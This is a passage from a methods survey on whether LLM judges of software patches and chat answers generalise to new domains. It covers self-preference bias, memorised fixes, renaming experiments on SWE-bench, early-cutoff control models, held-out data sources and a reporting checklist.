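Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could identify which of the three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy. In a later run with Gemini 2.0, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits.

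The main experiment has no human labels, so it shows that the judges' disagreements favour their own students, but not which judge is wrong. A further test with human verdicts supports a bias. GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers by its students, such as Vicuna, 17.8 points more often than it made the opposite mistake. Changing the prompt did not help, but correcting the judge's scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

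A judge's bias towards answers from related models can look like transfer when the same model, or one trained on its outputs, writes answers in both the old domain and the new one. Martinez and Franch found that Claude models dominated the SWE-bench leaderboards up to September 2025, so a Claude judge grading those entries is often grading work from its own model family. *Preference Leakage* does not show how much this bias affects verdicts on patches, because its experiments measured preferences between chat answers. In those experiments, the bias was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and clearer for programming, which often has several acceptable solutions.

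A judge may favour a related model for reasons other than their relationship. GPT-6 Sol preferred GPT-4o on retail conversations, for example, but the company's rule about tool calls seems to explain that preference.

### What each check can rule out

Text matching requires access to the training data, so it is most useful for the datasets developers use to fine-tune a judge. A long match is good evidence that an item repeats training data, but the absence of matches is only weak evidence that the item is new, because matching misses paraphrases and translations. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that matching becomes less adequate as training corpora grow to trillions of tokens. Matching also cannot detect kinship between models, which can have a similar style even when their text has no sentences in common.

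A judge cannot have memorised the fix for an issue dated after its training cutoff, provided that the cutoff is accurate and the judge cannot search the web. It may still be familiar with the project or related to the writer. A lower score on newer issues is also hard to interpret. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% of 110 issues from after its release. The newer issues came from a different collection and may have been harder.

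Another option is to hold out whole repositories, which stops a judge from relying on names and conventions it learned from the same projects during fine-tuning. SWE-Critix split its data by issue, so it lacked this protection. Holding out repositories offers little protection against overlap with general training data, which probably includes any popular public project.

Hiding part of the input shows what a judge can do without it. A judge that is not given the patch will return the same verdict on every patch for an issue, apart from random variation, so any remaining accuracy comes from prior knowledge or guesses about which issues agents tend to solve. If the judge is given the patch but not the issue, a high J might mean that it has memorised the fix, or only that bad patches often look bad. A low J does not rule out memorisation, because the judge may need the issue's wording to recall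 the fix.

Rewriting the items is more informative. Chen and colleagues made four kinds of change to SWE-bench Verified without altering how the programs behave:

1. A language model reworded the issue, and an engineer checked that the meaning was the same.
2. A translation program gave the project's files, classes and functions new names. For example, Django's `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`.
3. Another program changed the order of functions and classes within files.
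4. An agent rewrote the code near the fix in a different style but left the bug in place.

For the last two changes, they kept a rewritten version only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. The table shows the percentage of problems agents solved.

| Version of the problem | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
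| Issue reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| New names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| New order | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code near the fix rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Rewording the issue made little difference, so a researcher who only paraphrases the questions may wrongly conclude there is no overlap. New names had the largest effect of any single change. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points with all four changes, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage.

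The new names also remove useful information, however. Unlike `QuerySet`, `LedgerSuite` doesn't indicate that the class deals with queries. To check whether the changes made the problems harder in themselves, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the 110 newer issues. GPT-5.4 mini solved 17.27% (19 issues) in both versions, which supports their view that the drop on Verified comes from lost familiarity. The support is limited because the numbers are small. GPT-5.4 mini lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be only four or five issues, which chance could easily hide.

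The same method could work for judges. A researcher would apply the new names to the issue, the repository and the patch, and compare J before and after. J should fall more for a judge that relies on a remembered fix than for one that reads the code. Chen and colleagues tested only agents that write patches, so the size of the effect on judges is unknown.

The last check is to leave a whole domain out of the judge's training, as PolicyGuard's developers did. This tests whether training as a judge carries over to that domain, but the starting model may already know the domain from general training. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the starting model on the same items. Both models share that general training, so memory from it is less likely to explain any gain the judge shows over the starting model.

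### A control model with an earlier cutoff

Newer issues can be both harder and less familiar. A second model with an earlier training cutoff can help separate the two causes. In this invented example, the judge's training data ends in December 2025 and the control model's ends in December 2023. Both grade the same patches, written by one agent, for issues from 2024 and 2026. The judge's training data may include the 2024 fixes, but the control's includes no fixes from either year.

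| Model | J on 2024 issues | J on 2026 issues | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (cutoff December 2025) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Control (cutoff December 2023) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The control had no fixes to remember in either set, so its drop of 0.08 must reflect greater difficulty. If the newer patches are harder for the judge by the same amount, the rest of its drop is an estimate of lost overlap:

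0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07

Without the 2026 issues, the researcher would have reported a J of 0.50 for a judge whose expected J on new work is 0.35. Having found that 0.15 difference, the researcher might have attributed all of it to memorisation if there had been no control.

The estimate depends on how difficulty affects the two models. If difficulty instead reduces J by the same proportion in both, the judge should keep 80% of its J, as the control does. It would then reach 0.40 on the newer issues, and lost overlap would explain only 0.05 of its drop. This assumption is more doubtful when the control is much weaker than the judge, so the best control is an earlier model of similar ability.

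The test also needs a lot of data. With 200 correct and 200 failed patches in each set, the estimate of 0.07 would have a standard error of about 0.09 if the errors in the four J values were independent. About 1,200 of each per set would reduce it to 0.035. Using the same patches for both models should also reduce the error somewhat. Several patches for one issue provide less information than the same number for different issues.

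### Leaving out one data source

Two studies tried to measure generalisation by leaving out part of their data. The first is about choosing among judges. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built a system called Jury-on-Demand that predicts which of ten language models will judge a given text reliably. For each judge, they trained a classifier on features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic, to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. The system picks the K judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving judge i the weight

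w_i = r_i / (r_1 + … + r_K)

where r_i is its predicted reliability.

The system was trained on all but one of the data sources for a task, then tested on the omitted source to measure its performance on unfamiliar data. The table gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Source left out | Task | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury | Best single judge |
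|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Relevance of answers | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | Relevance of answers | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MS MARCO | Relevance of answers | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DialSummEval | Support for summaries | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| SummEval | Support for summaries | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| TL;DR | Support for summaries | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| UniSumEval | Support for summaries | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

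Jury-on-Demand did best on six of the seven sources. The best single judge is a demanding baseline, because it differs from source to source and a developer could identify it only with labels from the new source. But the margins over that judge are only 0.01 to 0.03, with no measure of their variation. In the main experiments, results for individual sources often varied by 0.05 or more between runs.

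The split is sound, since the held-out source played no part in training the classifiers or choosing the jury. But it tests a modest change, because the system had labelled examples of the same task, scored on the same criterion, and only the collection of texts was new. The experiment does not show whether a system trained on summaries could choose judges for software patches. It also does not control for the judges' own exposure, as all ten may have seen these public datasets in general training.

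### Categories built before the split

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Formalism Trap*, held out a whole benchmark. Their 22,500 records of agents' work and judges' verdicts came in equal parts from GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations. They trained a classifier on two of the benchmarks to predict a certain kind of judge error on the third. The AUC was 0.74 with SWE-bench held out and averaged 0.75 across the three benchmarks. They describe this as zero-shot transfer.

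The error in question is a judge that praises the reasoning behind an answer it has itself marked wrong. Shehata and Li calculate it from two numbers in each record, the judge's score for the reasoning (1 to 5) and its verdict on the answer (0 or 1):

D = (score − 1) / 4 − verdict

A record counts as an error if D is above 0.5, which happens when the verdict is 0 and the score is 4 or 5.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, produced the features. It read every record, labelled anything suspicious, and grouped the labels from all three benchmarks into 531 categories. Shehata and Li set one benchmark aside only after this step, so the categories already reflected the benchmark that was supposed to be unseen.

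A more serious problem is that Gemini read the complete records, including the judge's score and verdict. It could see a score of 5 next to a verdict of 0 and write a label describing the mismatch. One of the strongest predictors is a category called "EVALUATOR_CAPTURE", which is Shehata and Li's name for the error itself, so the classifier was partly predicting the error from a description of it. No prediction is needed when the score and verdict are available, because D can be calculated exactly from them.

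The AUC of 0.74 therefore does not show that one can predict a judge's errors in a new domain. To test that, Shehata and Li would have to have Gemini label the agent's work without access to anything the judge wrote, and finalise the categories using two benchmarks before looking at the third. Agent GPA raises a similar doubt because it is unclear which traces the prompt optimiser used.

### A reporting checklist

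A claim that an evaluator works in a new domain is much easier to assess if its developers report the following:

1. The starting model, its training cutoff, and all data used for fine-tuning, choosing prompts and setting thresholds.
2. The dates of the test items, with separate results for those before and after the cutoff.
3. The method and results of any text matching, and the score without the matched items.
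4. The models that wrote the training answers and the test answers, and their relationship to the judge.
5. Everything the judge could read, including comments on the issue, references, the project's later history and the web.
6. J on the original and rewritten items, with the numbers of correct and failed outputs, for the judge, its starting model and a control with an earlier cutoff.
7. What the test held out (questions, repositories, answer-writers, data sources or whole benchmarks), and every step that used the held-out part before the split.
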